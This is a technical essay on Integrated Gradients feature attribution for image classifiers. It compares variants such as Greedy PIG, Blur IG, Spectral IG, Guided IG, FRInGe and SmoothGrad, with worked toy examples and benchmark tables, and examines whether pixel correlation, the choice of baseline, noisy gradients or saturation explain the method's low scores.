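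In this test, IG was nearly perfect at every layer. This was predictable because a pixel that can't affect the output always has a gradient of zero. Grad-CAM applied to the last layer did worse. When Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the output. So IG's poor result on ordinary grids isn't due to crediting pixels that have no influence. But the strict test checks only whether the credit falls on the right photograph, not whether IG divides it correctly among the pixels there.

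A calculation shows how IG can do badly on the ordinary grid. Suppose the positive attributions on the right photograph add up to 100 and the negative ones to −90, while each of the other three photographs has +95 and −95. Only the right photograph raises the score overall, by 10. But it gets just 26% of the positive attribution (100 of 385), barely more than the 25% it would get from an even map. If we add up the attributions within each photograph before looking at the signs, its share is 100%.

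Blurring the map has a similar effect, because nearby positive and negative values cancel. Rao and colleagues blurred IG's pixel maps and found that the score rose as the blur widened. With the widest blur on VGG11, IG applied to the pixels beat Grad-CAM applied to the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores across images also rose, from 0.34 without blurring to 0.80 with a blur whose standard deviation was about 32 pixels, then fell to 0.71 when the blur was twice as wide. On Resnet18, it rose from 0.18 to 0.63.

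Blurring was less reliable for a cruder method that multiplies a single gradient by the input. It helped on VGG11 but not on Resnet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves part of the information into constant terms. Batch normalisation probably affects IG less because IG's attributions add up to the change in score whatever those constants are.

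*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet and the much deeper ResNet152. On all of them, IG improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer. Grad-CAM did poorly except near the last layer. LRP did well at every layer, but only with suitable settings.

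These results suggest that single pixels are too small to be useful units for IG's attributions. The large positive and negative values on neighbouring pixels are hard to interpret separately, but their sum over a region can still show where the evidence is. This fits the redundancy explanation, but it fits equally well with gradients that fluctuate for reasons unrelated to correlations in the data. The grid tests can't distinguish these explanations, because neither blurring a map nor moving to a later layer uses information about which pixels are correlated.

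Applying IG at a later layer also makes the problem easier. At the last layer, IG has to explain only the final classification step, not how the network turned pixels into features. The map is also coarse, with 14 by 14 positions for a whole grid on Resnet18, and each position depends on pixels from a large area. A highlighted position shows roughly where the network found a feature, but not which pixels produced it.

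## Versions of the method that take pixel correlations into account

Several researchers have changed IG in ways that could help it with correlated pixels, and each change can be used to test whether IG scores poorly because it ignores correlation. If that is the cause, a version that takes correlation into account should score higher than IG, and it should gain more than a version that only smooths the map or one that optimises the quantity the test measures.

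### Choosing pixels in rounds

Greedy PIG, the method of Axiotis and colleagues, is the repair most openly aimed at correlation. (PIG stands for "path integrated gradients", their name for IG.) IG calculates all the attributions at once, while Greedy PIG works in rounds:

1. Calculate IG from the current baseline, which is plain grey in the first round.
2. Select the pixels with the highest attributions and record those attributions.
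3. Give the selected pixels their image values in the baseline, and repeat with the remaining pixels.

For the score $x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1), IG gives each pixel ½. If Greedy PIG selects one pixel per round, it first picks either pixel and records ½ for it. The baseline then has that pixel at 1, so the score equals the other pixel's value, and the other pixel receives 1 in the next round. The attributions add up to 1.5, although the score rises only from 0 to 1. Greedy PIG therefore does not satisfy completeness, but this matters little if we need only a ranking.

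Axiotis and colleagues justify the rounds with a bound on how far IG can be from a pixel's marginal gain, which is the change in score when we add that pixel alone to the baseline. Let $g(w)$ be the score when each pixel $i$ has moved a fraction $w_i$ of the way from baseline to image, and let $e_i$ be the point where pixel $i$ has moved all the way and the others have not moved. If $g$ has continuous second derivatives, then

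$$\Big|\,\mathrm{IG}_i - \big[g(e_i) - g(0)\big]\Big| \le \frac12 \max_{w,\,k}\Big|\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial w_k\,\partial w_j}(w)\Big| .$$

At point $t$ on IG's path, the other pixels have moved a fraction $t$ of the way. This changes the derivative for pixel $i$ by at most $t$ times the maximum on the right, and $t$ averages ½ over the path. The gap can equal the bound. For $x_1x_2$, the mixed second derivative is 1, so the bound is ½, and IG gives each pixel ½ although its marginal gain is 0.

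Axiotis and colleagues call the right-hand side of the bound the amount of correlation between the variables. But a model's second derivatives measure interaction, and changing the dataset doesn't change them. The suppressor example $x_1 - x_2$ has correlated pixels but no second derivatives, so IG equals the marginal gain exactly. Because the model is linear, its gradient is the same in every round of Greedy PIG, which therefore returns the same +4 and −3 as IG. The bound also doesn't measure how far IG is from the Shapley value, and for $x_1x_2$ the two are equal.

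Their lemma on redundancy has the same limitation. It concerns copies of a feature that the model uses only through their maximum, so once one is present the others add nothing. With a baseline of zero, IG gives all the copies the same attribution, assuming the software divides the gradient of a maximum equally among tied inputs. Axiotis and colleagues conclude that copies of the top feature could take all the top places. This can happen only with a limited number of copies, because they share a fixed total. If one feature has an attribution of 10 and the next best has 3, three copies of the first get 3.33 each and fill the top three places, but four copies get 2.5 each and all rank below the other feature. Both rankings are poor if we want a few pixels that together produce the score. Greedy PIG avoids the problem because once it has selected one copy, the rest get zero.

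This redundancy is in the model rather than in the data. If two pixels are equal in every photograph but the model's output depends only on the first, Greedy PIG gives them attributions of 1 and 0, as IG does. Conditional Shapley gives them equal credit. Axiotis and colleagues say they don't want equal credit for redundant features, because they want to find a small set of features that is enough to produce the prediction.

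Their theory does involve correlation in another task, choosing features for a whole data set. There $g$ measures how well the model fits all the examples, and in linear regression the second derivatives of $g$ contain the products of the features summed over the data. In their test on a data set of advertisement clicks, a network retrained on the ten features that Greedy PIG chose had a loss of 0.4627, slightly better than 0.4641 with IG's choice.

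On photographs, where $g$ is the score for a single image, the gain was far larger. Axiotis and colleagues ranked the 150,528 colour values in each of 1,466 ImageNet photographs. They then revealed the values on a grey background, highest-ranked first, and recorded the probability that MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, gave the predicted class. Greedy PIG used 100 rounds of 20 steps, so it needed the same 2,000 gradients as IG. The table shows the area under the median curve.

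| Method | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.19 |
| Guided IG | 0.26 |
| IG | 0.26 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.44 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.85 |

On ResNet50, IG scored 0.39 and Greedy PIG 0.93. In one photograph of a tabby cat, the top 15,000 values from IG produced a probability of 0.00003 for "tabby", while the top 15,000 from Greedy PIG produced 0.997.

Much of this gain probably arises because Greedy PIG searches for colour values that raise the class probability on a grey background, which is the same probability the test measures. The selected values can therefore score well even if the network doesn't depend on them in the intact photograph. Axiotis and colleagues acknowledge that these values can make the network much more confident than the full image does. Averaging IG over noisy copies of the image achieved about 30% of the gain without any adaptive selection.

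The pointing test is better evidence because a high probability doesn't raise the score. Axiotis and colleagues built 25 two-by-two grids of photographs and counted a success when most of the top 15,000 values for a class fell on the photograph of that class. IG succeeded in 66% of cases and Greedy PIG in 83%. Greedy PIG seems to locate the evidence better, although 100 cases is a small sample. This may not be because it accounts for correlations. After the first round, the network receives partly revealed images instead of evenly dimmed ones, and its gradients may be more useful on those images.

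### Keeping the path among realistic images

If IG scores badly because the images on its path are unlike photographs, a path through realistic images should help. Two variants create such a path with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other rebuilds the image from it. Enhanced IG moves in a straight line from the code of the baseline to the code of the image. Manifold IG takes the shortest route across the set of images that the autoencoder can produce.

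*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both variants on ImageNet. The first three columns of scores in the table give the insertion score minus the deletion score. The last three give results from a pointing game, which checks whether a map points to the object without altering the photograph. Higher scores are better in all six columns.

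| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 | Pointing, ResNet18 | Pointing, VGG16 | Pointing, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.561 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 | 0.558 | 0.564 | 0.561 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.608 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.625 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.676 | 0.663 | 0.669 |

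The realistic paths barely changed the removal scores, and the pointing results were mixed. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, report similar results on six networks. Manifold IG's insertion score was better than IG's on three networks and worse on the other three, and its deletion score was worse on all six.

These are imperfect tests of the idea. The path can only be as realistic as the autoencoder's images, and Martino and Tschiatschek used a short path of 12 points and averaged the gradients instead of integrating them segment by segment. But there is also a reason to expect little from a realistic path. In the earlier model $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, IG gives two equal pixels attributions of 11 and −10. A more realistic path can't correct this because the model is linear, so only a different baseline can change the attributions.

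Geodesic IG, which Salek and Enguehard introduced in 2025, also follows a shortest path, but it measures distance by how strongly the classifier responds to a change. The path therefore tends to avoid regions where the gradient is steep. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests, Geodesic IG beat IG on insertion and deletion for all six networks. Respecting pixel correlations can't explain this gain, because the method uses no information about which images are realistic. However, the sizes of its attributions were unreliable. On a measure of how well attributions predict the effect of small random changes, its error was in the thousands, compared with less than 1 for IG.

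Martino and Tschiatschek's own method, FRInGe, replaces the baseline image with a baseline prediction in which all classes are equally likely. It starts from the photograph and alters it in small steps, so that the predicted probabilities follow the shortest path towards that uniform prediction. It measures the path's length with the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard way to measure distance between probability distributions. At each step, one smoothing term penalises rough changes to the image and another removes roughness already in it. FRInGe then adds up the gradients over the altered images.

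Martino and Tschiatschek also tested FRInGe without the smoothing terms, choosing the settings for that version separately. The table gives insertion scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe without smoothing | 0.557 | 0.347 | 0.403 | 0.488 | 0.519 | 0.382 |
| IG | 0.647 | 0.415 | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.587 | 0.450 |
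| Manifold IG | 0.644 | 0.405 | 0.491 | 0.578 | 0.609 | 0.433 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.668 | 0.430 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.490 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.690 | 0.477 | 0.582 | 0.646 | 0.682 | 0.522 |
| FRInGe | 0.709 | 0.492 | 0.581 | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.503 |
| Blur IG | 0.758 | 0.563 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.567 |

Without smoothing, FRInGe did worse than IG on both insertion and deletion for every network. With smoothing, it did about as well as the much simpler SmoothGrad on insertion, but worse on deletion for all six networks. FRInGe's advantage over IG on these two measures therefore depends on smoothing.

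FRInGe did better on the magnitude-aligned score, which also takes the sizes of the attributions into account. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597 for insertion, compared with 0.488 for SmoothGrad and 0.443 for IG, but that lead also disappeared without smoothing, when FRInGe scored 0.399. FRInGe is also slow. It takes 44 to 319 seconds per image, depending on the network, while IG with 300 steps takes 2 to 15 seconds.

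### Baselines taken from real or generated images

Other methods keep IG's straight path but choose a more realistic baseline. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (*Local Path Integration for Attribution*) draw baselines from training images that the classifier treats similarly to the image being explained. They run the classifier on the whole training set and cluster the outputs, using nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. For a new image, they find its cluster, draw 20 representative images from it as baselines, and calculate one gradient at a random point on the line from each baseline to the image.

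Expected gradients does the same with baselines from the whole training set, so comparing the two isolates the effect of using similar images. Yang and colleagues tested both on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Better methods get higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
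| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Drawing baselines from similar images improved insertion noticeably but barely changed deletion. Almost all of the deletion improvement came from replacing the black baseline with training images of any kind. On ResNet-34, IG did worse than a random ranking on deletion, and the plain gradient did better than every other method in the table. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests, expected gradients did slightly better than IG on deletion for all six networks. On insertion, expected gradients scored lower than IG on three networks and about the same or slightly higher on the other three.

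Local Path Integration probably doesn't work by respecting correlations between pixels. The image halfway between two photographs of dogs is a double exposure of both dogs, which is no more realistic than a dimmed photograph. Yang and colleagues explain the method differently. They think of the network as a patchwork of linear functions and want the path to stay within the patch that contains the image. Suppose a model gives pixel 1 a weight of 1 and pixel 2 a weight of 3 when both pixels are at most 1, and swaps the weights when both are above 1. For the image (1.5, 1.5) and a black baseline, IG attributes 2.5 to pixel 1 and 3.5 to pixel 2, although pixel 1 matters three times as much near the image. A baseline close to the image gives the ratio 3:1.

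*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) constructs a baseline instead of drawing one from the data. The method is meant to explain why a classifier chose one class instead of another specific class, such as an apple instead of an orange. Both fruits are round, so the attributions should fall on the colour and not the shape. The ideal baseline is the realistic image of an orange that is closest to the apple photograph. It keeps everything in the photograph that doesn't distinguish the two classes, so IG gives those parts zero attribution.

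They produce this baseline with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The training rewards the generator for realistic images that stay close to the original and that the classifier under study assigns to the other class, so the baseline reflects what this classifier labels an orange. Shih and colleagues report that these baselines outperformed existing ones on several measures, both with IG and with other attribution methods.

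A baseline like this could in principle solve the suppressor problem. In the earlier example, the image is (4, 3), with a signal of 1 and noise of 3, and the model subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1. Suppose the other class has a signal of −1. If the generator changes only the signal, the baseline is (2, 3), and IG gives 2 to pixel 1 and 0 to pixel 2, the suppressor. But the closest image with a signal of −1, in ordinary straight-line distance, is (3, 4), which also changes the noise. With that baseline, both pixels get 1. So besides producing a realistic image close to the original, the generator has to keep the noise unchanged, which requires some knowledge of how signal and noise produce the pixels. Martin and Haufe's causal method needs the same kind of knowledge.

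### From blurred to sharp

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. If $L_s$ is the image at blur level $s$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{s_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L_s)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial L_{s,i}}{\partial s}\,ds .$$

Like IG, this method adds up each pixel's gradient times its change in value along the path, but a pixel can now brighten at one stage and darken at another. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan chose blurring because it removes detail without creating new features. A path from random noise can create patterns that aren't in the photograph, and the classifier may respond to them. They also argue that single pixels are never influential on their own, since the information in an image lies in edges and textures.

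The path also shows at what level of detail the network recognises an object. For a photograph of a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution accumulated while the blur was still fairly wide, as its standard deviation fell from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, most accumulated as it fell from 3 to 0, presumably because telling dog breeds apart requires fine detail. For an image of a container of eggnog, which the network classified correctly, Blur IG highlighted the label, while Grad-CAM and IG from a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which suggests that it relied on the label, as Blur IG indicated.

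Blur IG's scores depend strongly on the test. It had the best insertion score on all six of Martino and Tschiatschek's networks. However, they filled in missing pixels from a blurred copy of the photograph, and they warn that this may favour a method whose path consists of blurred copies. Blur IG scored below IG in the test by Axiotis and colleagues, which used a grey fill. In the pointing game, which doesn't alter the photograph, Blur IG beat IG on all three of Kim and colleagues' networks, by between 3 and 10 percentage points. Its improvement in locating objects therefore seems real, but smaller than the insertion scores suggest.

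Spectral IG, Kim and colleagues' own method, also goes from coarse to fine, but it adapts the order to each photograph. It treats the difference between the photograph and a black image as a table of numbers, one table for each colour channel. Singular value decomposition writes such a table as a sum of simple patterns,

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

in which each pattern multiplies a vertical profile $u_i$ by a horizontal profile $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The strongest patterns usually describe large shapes and the weakest describe fine texture and noise. IG brings in all the patterns at the same rate, while Spectral IG brings in the strong ones first, with some overlap. It roughly doubled IG's removal score on ResNet18 and InceptionV3 and also had the best pointing scores.

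A separate experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that much of this gain doesn't require the new path. They changed the baseline for IG and Spectral IG on ResNet18 and measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on 500 photographs.

| Baseline | IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | 0.304 | 0.314 |

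IG with a straight path achieved more than three quarters of Spectral IG's gain when its baseline was changed from black to a blurred copy of the image. When both methods started from the blurred copy, the choice of path changed the result by only 0.01.

Kim and colleagues also tried a path that adds fixed wave patterns from low to high frequency. Its score averaged 0.273 over three data sets and three networks, compared with 0.288 for IG and 0.405 for Spectral IG. Going from coarse to fine is therefore not enough by itself, and patterns fitted to each photograph work better than fixed ones. But Spectral IG gets its patterns from a single image, not from how pixels vary together across many images.

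Blurring arguably respects correlation, because it replaces each pixel with a rough estimate based on its neighbours, much as conditional Shapley fills in absent pixels from present ones. A blurred photograph preserves the similarity of neighbouring pixels better than speckle does. But the estimate also uses the pixel that is supposed to be absent, and blurring applies the same rule to every kind of image. Blurring also doesn't solve the redundancy problem. In the model $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, suppose the blurred baseline gives both pixels the value 0.8. For the image (1, 1), the attributions are then 2.2 and −2 instead of 11 and −10. They are smaller because the baseline is closer to the image, but their ratio is the same, so they are just as misleading about the pixels' relative importance.

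### Networks that learn Shapley values

Some methods take correlation into account more directly, by using the training data to learn what absent pixels probably contained. FastSHAP (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) trains two extra networks. One learns to reproduce the classifier's output when parts of the image are missing, as in Frye and colleagues' experiment with digits. The other learns to predict the resulting Shapley values in a single step. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applies the idea to transformers, which can leave out patches of an image instead of filling them with a colour. In both papers, the new method scored better than IG on tests that insert or delete parts of the image.

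These methods approximate conditional Shapley, so accounting for pixel correlations may well contribute to their success. But two other differences from IG also help their scores. The second network learns from the classifier's outputs on partly masked images, which are close to what the tests measure. For photographs, it also attributes to patches, whereas IG attributes to pixels, and solid regions score better on removal tests.

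Using patches as players also changes the Shapley value. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$, with all pixels at 1 and a black baseline, IG and Baseline Shapley both give each pixel ⅓. If we merge pixels 1 and 2 into one patch, Baseline Shapley gives ½ each to the patch and pixel 3, because it treats them as two equal players. IG gives the patch ⅔, the sum of its pixels' attributions. So IG approximates the Shapley value of the patches poorly here, even though it matches the Shapley value of the pixels exactly. To measure the effect of correlation, we should compare conditional Shapley with Baseline Shapley on the same patches, because the two then differ only in how they treat absent patches.

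### Adding up attributions over regions

XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a step after IG without changing IG itself. As Axiotis and colleagues describe it, XRAI calculates IG for the pixels and then repeatedly selects the region of the image with the largest total attribution. Axiotis and colleagues also built a version of Greedy PIG that selects square blocks and recalculates IG after each selection.

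Of all the repairs, adding up attributions has the clearest theoretical link to redundancy. The four models from before return the same output whenever two pixels are equal, but their IG attributions differ: 1 and 0, 0 and 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 2 and −1. The attributions sum to 1 in every case, as they do for $x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ with any $k$. The total for a region measures what happens when its pixels change together, so it doesn't depend on how the model would respond if one of two equal pixels changed alone. If the pixels in each region always rise and fall together, and different regions vary independently, the total depends only on the model's behaviour on realistic images.

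Real regions meet these conditions only approximately, and suppressors can violate them badly. If the signal pixel and the noise pixel lie in the same region, their attributions of +4 and −3 add up to 1, as they should. But if the object is in one region and the wall that reveals the lighting is in another, the two regions' totals are still +4 and −3.

The calculation explains why Rao and colleagues' blurred IG maps located objects so much better than the unblurred ones, since blurring also adds up nearby attributions. An improvement from using regions doesn't establish that correlation was the cause, because adding up neighbouring values also cancels gradient noise unrelated to the data, and removal tests give solid regions higher scores in any case. A fair experiment would compare regions of pixels that vary together in the training data with arbitrary regions of the same size and shape,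 and score both with a test that doesn't favour compact maps. This is easier with brain scans or synthetic images, where a given position shows the same thing in every image, than with ordinary photographs.

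## Other suspected causes: the baseline, noisy gradients and saturation

Several variants of IG scored higher without using any information about which pixels are correlated. For example, starting from a blurred copy of the photograph helped, as did averaging over noisy copies. These gains suggest other causes for IG's low scores, such as a badly chosen baseline, noisy gradients, too few integration steps, or the way the network was trained.

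### A pixel that matches the baseline

IG gives a pixel zero attribution when its value equals the baseline, even if the model's score depends on that pixel. Suppose an image has one pixel and the score is $f(x) = 1 - x$, which rises as the pixel gets darker. If the pixel is black ($x = 0$), the score is 1. With a black baseline ($x' = 0$), the factor $x - x'$ is zero, so the pixel's attribution is 0. With a white baseline ($x' = 1$), that factor and the derivative are both −1, so the attribution is 1.

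The zero is defensible because the black baseline also scores 1, so there is no difference to explain. With two pixels, however, IG can credit the wrong one. Let the score be $(1-x_1)\,x_2$, which is high for a dark object on a bright background, and let the image be (0, 1). A black baseline and a white one both score 0. IG gives a credit of 1 to the background and 0 to the object with the black baseline, and the reverse with the white one. Baseline Shapley gives the same answers, since only one pixel differs from the baseline in each case. Both methods give no credit to pixels that match the baseline, so this flaw can't explain why they disagree, and it would exist even if all pixels were independent.

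*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the effect on photographs. In one example, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. The article considers four replacements for a plain colour, and each has a drawback:

- The image farthest from the photograph never matches it, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph.
- A blurred copy gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
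- Uniform random noise matches some pixels by chance.
- So does Gaussian noise around the photograph.

Averaging over many random baselines removes the chance matches. Expected gradients, the method behind SHAP's fast approximation, does this. Erion and colleagues introduced it in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019):

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

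Here $D$ is usually the set of training images. Erion and colleagues presented the method as a way to avoid choosing a baseline, but the user has to choose a distribution instead. The blindness doesn't always disappear. In a linear model, pixel $i$ gets its weight $w_i$ times the difference between its value and its average over $D$, so a pixel of exactly average brightness gets zero. In a nonlinear model, the contributions from darker and brighter baselines need not cancel.

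*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines on 1,000 photographs using Inception V4, a convolutional network. When it replaced the top-ranked pixels, the score fell faster with baselines from the training images or uniform noise than with most others. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map, when it instead replaced a box around the centre of each map.

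*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) measured how the baseline affects localisation. The score measures how well a map separates the object's pixels, as marked by people, from the rest of the image (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). For an Inception network on ImageNet, IG scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 averaged over black and white, and 0.689 averaged over two random baselines. On photographs of the retina, the same changes lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.824 and 0.791 respectively. The baseline mattered much more in Kim and colleagues' removal test, where a blurred baseline nearly doubled IG's score.

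Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) shows that these two aims can conflict, because DETR, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, still produces boxes and class scores when its input is entirely black. Cui and Fan conclude that the user should choose the baseline from the input alone and read the attributions as explaining the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the baseline. That is the correct reading of completeness, but it doesn't help with dark objects, and Cui and Fan keep black as their default.

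They also propose judging attributions only by how closely their sum matches that difference, but a map that assigned the whole difference to one corner pixel would get a perfect score.

### The flat part of the path

Sundararajan and colleagues integrated along a path so that the steep early part would count, but the flat part also counts and is often longer. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) split the path where the class's logit has completed 90% of its rise, computed the attributions from each part separately, and averaged the results over 2,500 ImageNet photographs. In the table, size is the sum of the attributions' absolute values. The removal score is the area between two curves, one for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and one for removing the highest-ranked first, and higher is better.

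| Network | Position of the split | Size of flat part ÷ steep part | Removal score, whole path | Removal score, steep part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.249 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.146 | 0.171 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.128 | 0.142 |

By completeness, the attributions from the flat part add up to only a tenth of the total change in the logit. But their absolute values are about twice as large as those from the steep part, so most of them must cancel out.

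A small model shows how this can happen. Let two pixels be equal in every photograph, and let the score be

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1,\,0.3) + (x_1 - x_2).$$

On the path from black to (1, 1), the score rises to 0.3 by $\alpha = 0.3$ and then stays there. In the flat part the gradient is (1, −1), so each step adds as much to pixel 1's attribution as it subtracts from pixel 2's. The flat part contributes 0.7 and −0.7 to the full IG attributions of 1.3 and −1. Without it, the attributions shrink to 0.6 and −0.3, but pixel 2's is still negative. The error here comes from redundancy, because the model's weights on two equal pixels are arbitrary, and saturation enlarges it.

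Dropping the flat part improved the removal score by 11% to 17% and made the maps less sensitive to small changes in the image. Saturation therefore explains some of IG's poor performance, but the gain is modest.

Explaining the class probability instead of the logit sometimes has a similar effect at no extra cost. If $F_t$ is the logit of class $t$ and $p_t$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t\Big[(1-p_t)\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{i\neq t}p_i\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x}\Big].$$

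When $p_t$ is close to 1, both $1-p_t$ and the other classes' probabilities are close to 0, so the gradients in the flat part nearly vanish. The gradient of the class's own logit shrinks to about 1% of its original size at $p_t = 0.99$, but only to 25% at $p_t = 0.5$. A network whose probability levels off at 0.5 therefore benefits little, which is why Miglani and colleagues don't regard this as a general solution.

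### Steering around large gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues found that, on the same flat stretches, the gradient was about ten times as large as the rate at which the score changed along the path. Most of the gradient was therefore perpendicular to the path. Because gradients at different points of the path were correlated, these perpendicular parts accumulated on pixels that had little to do with the class, instead of tending to cancel in the integral as they would if the gradient pointed in a new direction at every step.

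Their remedy, Guided IG, lets the network influence the path:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their image values, find the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their image values, add their contributions, and compute the gradient again.

Pixels with large gradients have to wait, in the hope that their gradients will have shrunk by the time they move. Consider the score

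$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 6x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2$$

with a black baseline and the image (1, 1). Pixel 2 matters only while pixel 1 is at an intermediate brightness, as it is all along IG's path. IG gives 0 to pixel 1 and 1 to pixel 2. Guided IG starts with pixel 2, whose derivative at the baseline is 0, and moves it all the way without changing the score. Pixel 1 then gets the full 1. Baseline Shapley also gives 1 and 0.

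This agreement doesn't always hold. On the synthetic benchmark that Zhuo and Ge used, Guided IG was slightly further from the Shapley values than IG. A different path also can't help when the pixels' effects are additive, as they are in the model with $\min(x_1, 0.3)$.

The table gives some of Kapishnikov and colleagues' localisation scores, with a black baseline for the methods that need one. Guided IG's path has to pass through anchors, which are points on IG's straight-line path, so more anchors keep it closer to IG. XRAI adds up IG's attributions over regions of the image.

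| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |

On ordinary photographs, changing the path helped more than changing the baseline, but less than averaging over noisy copies. The ranking was different on the retina images, though the sample had only 165 of them. Without anchors, Guided IG scored below the edge detector, and averaging over noise lowered the score by almost 0.2. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that scattered attributions suit these images better. If so, some of what looks like noise on photographs of large objects may be useful detail when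 the targets are small.

They also tested the methods on closed loops, from the photograph through two random images and back. They argue that every pixel's attribution should be zero on such a loop, since averaging over all possible paths would cancel each loop against its reverse. IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG. This comparison favours Guided IG somewhat, because Guided IG's path follows small gradients and so tends to give small attributions, whether or not they are right.

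### Averaging gradients and limiting their influence

SmoothGrad can't correct the attributions for a linear model, because the model's gradient is the same for every noisy copy of the image. Two equal pixels with IG attributions of 11 and −10 would keep those values, apart from sampling error. SmoothGrad's gains on photographs must therefore come from gradients that differ between nearly identical images.

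*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that this is related to correlation between pixels. A network may rely on one pixel in a correlated group, and independent noise breaks the correlation. This explanation works for a model like $\max(x_1, x_2)$. For the image (1, 0.99), IG from black gives all the credit to pixel 1. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both pixels, pixel 1 is larger only 53% of the time, so averaging IG over noisy copies splits the credit almost equally. But if the model's output depends only on pixel 1, that pixel still gets all the credit after averaging.

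This suggests that redundancy matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that IG mainly needs more realistic images. Averaging over photographs with independent noise in every pixel improved localisation considerably on ImageNet, even though such photographs are less realistic than dimmed ones.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, limit the influence of large gradients directly. At each step along the straight path, their method (ERIG) takes the change in the score and divides it among the pixels with weights

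$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is pixel $i$'s gradient and a higher $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a flat part of the path contributes almost nothing. With IG, by contrast, large positive and negative contributions can cancel in the total and still remain in the map. The formula also lacks the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the baseline can receive credit.

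However, ERIG also gives credit to pixels the network ignores. With $\tau = 3$, the value Myana and colleagues recommend, gradients of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.79 and 0.21. ERIG therefore breaks the null-player condition and can't serve as an approximation to Baseline Shapley.

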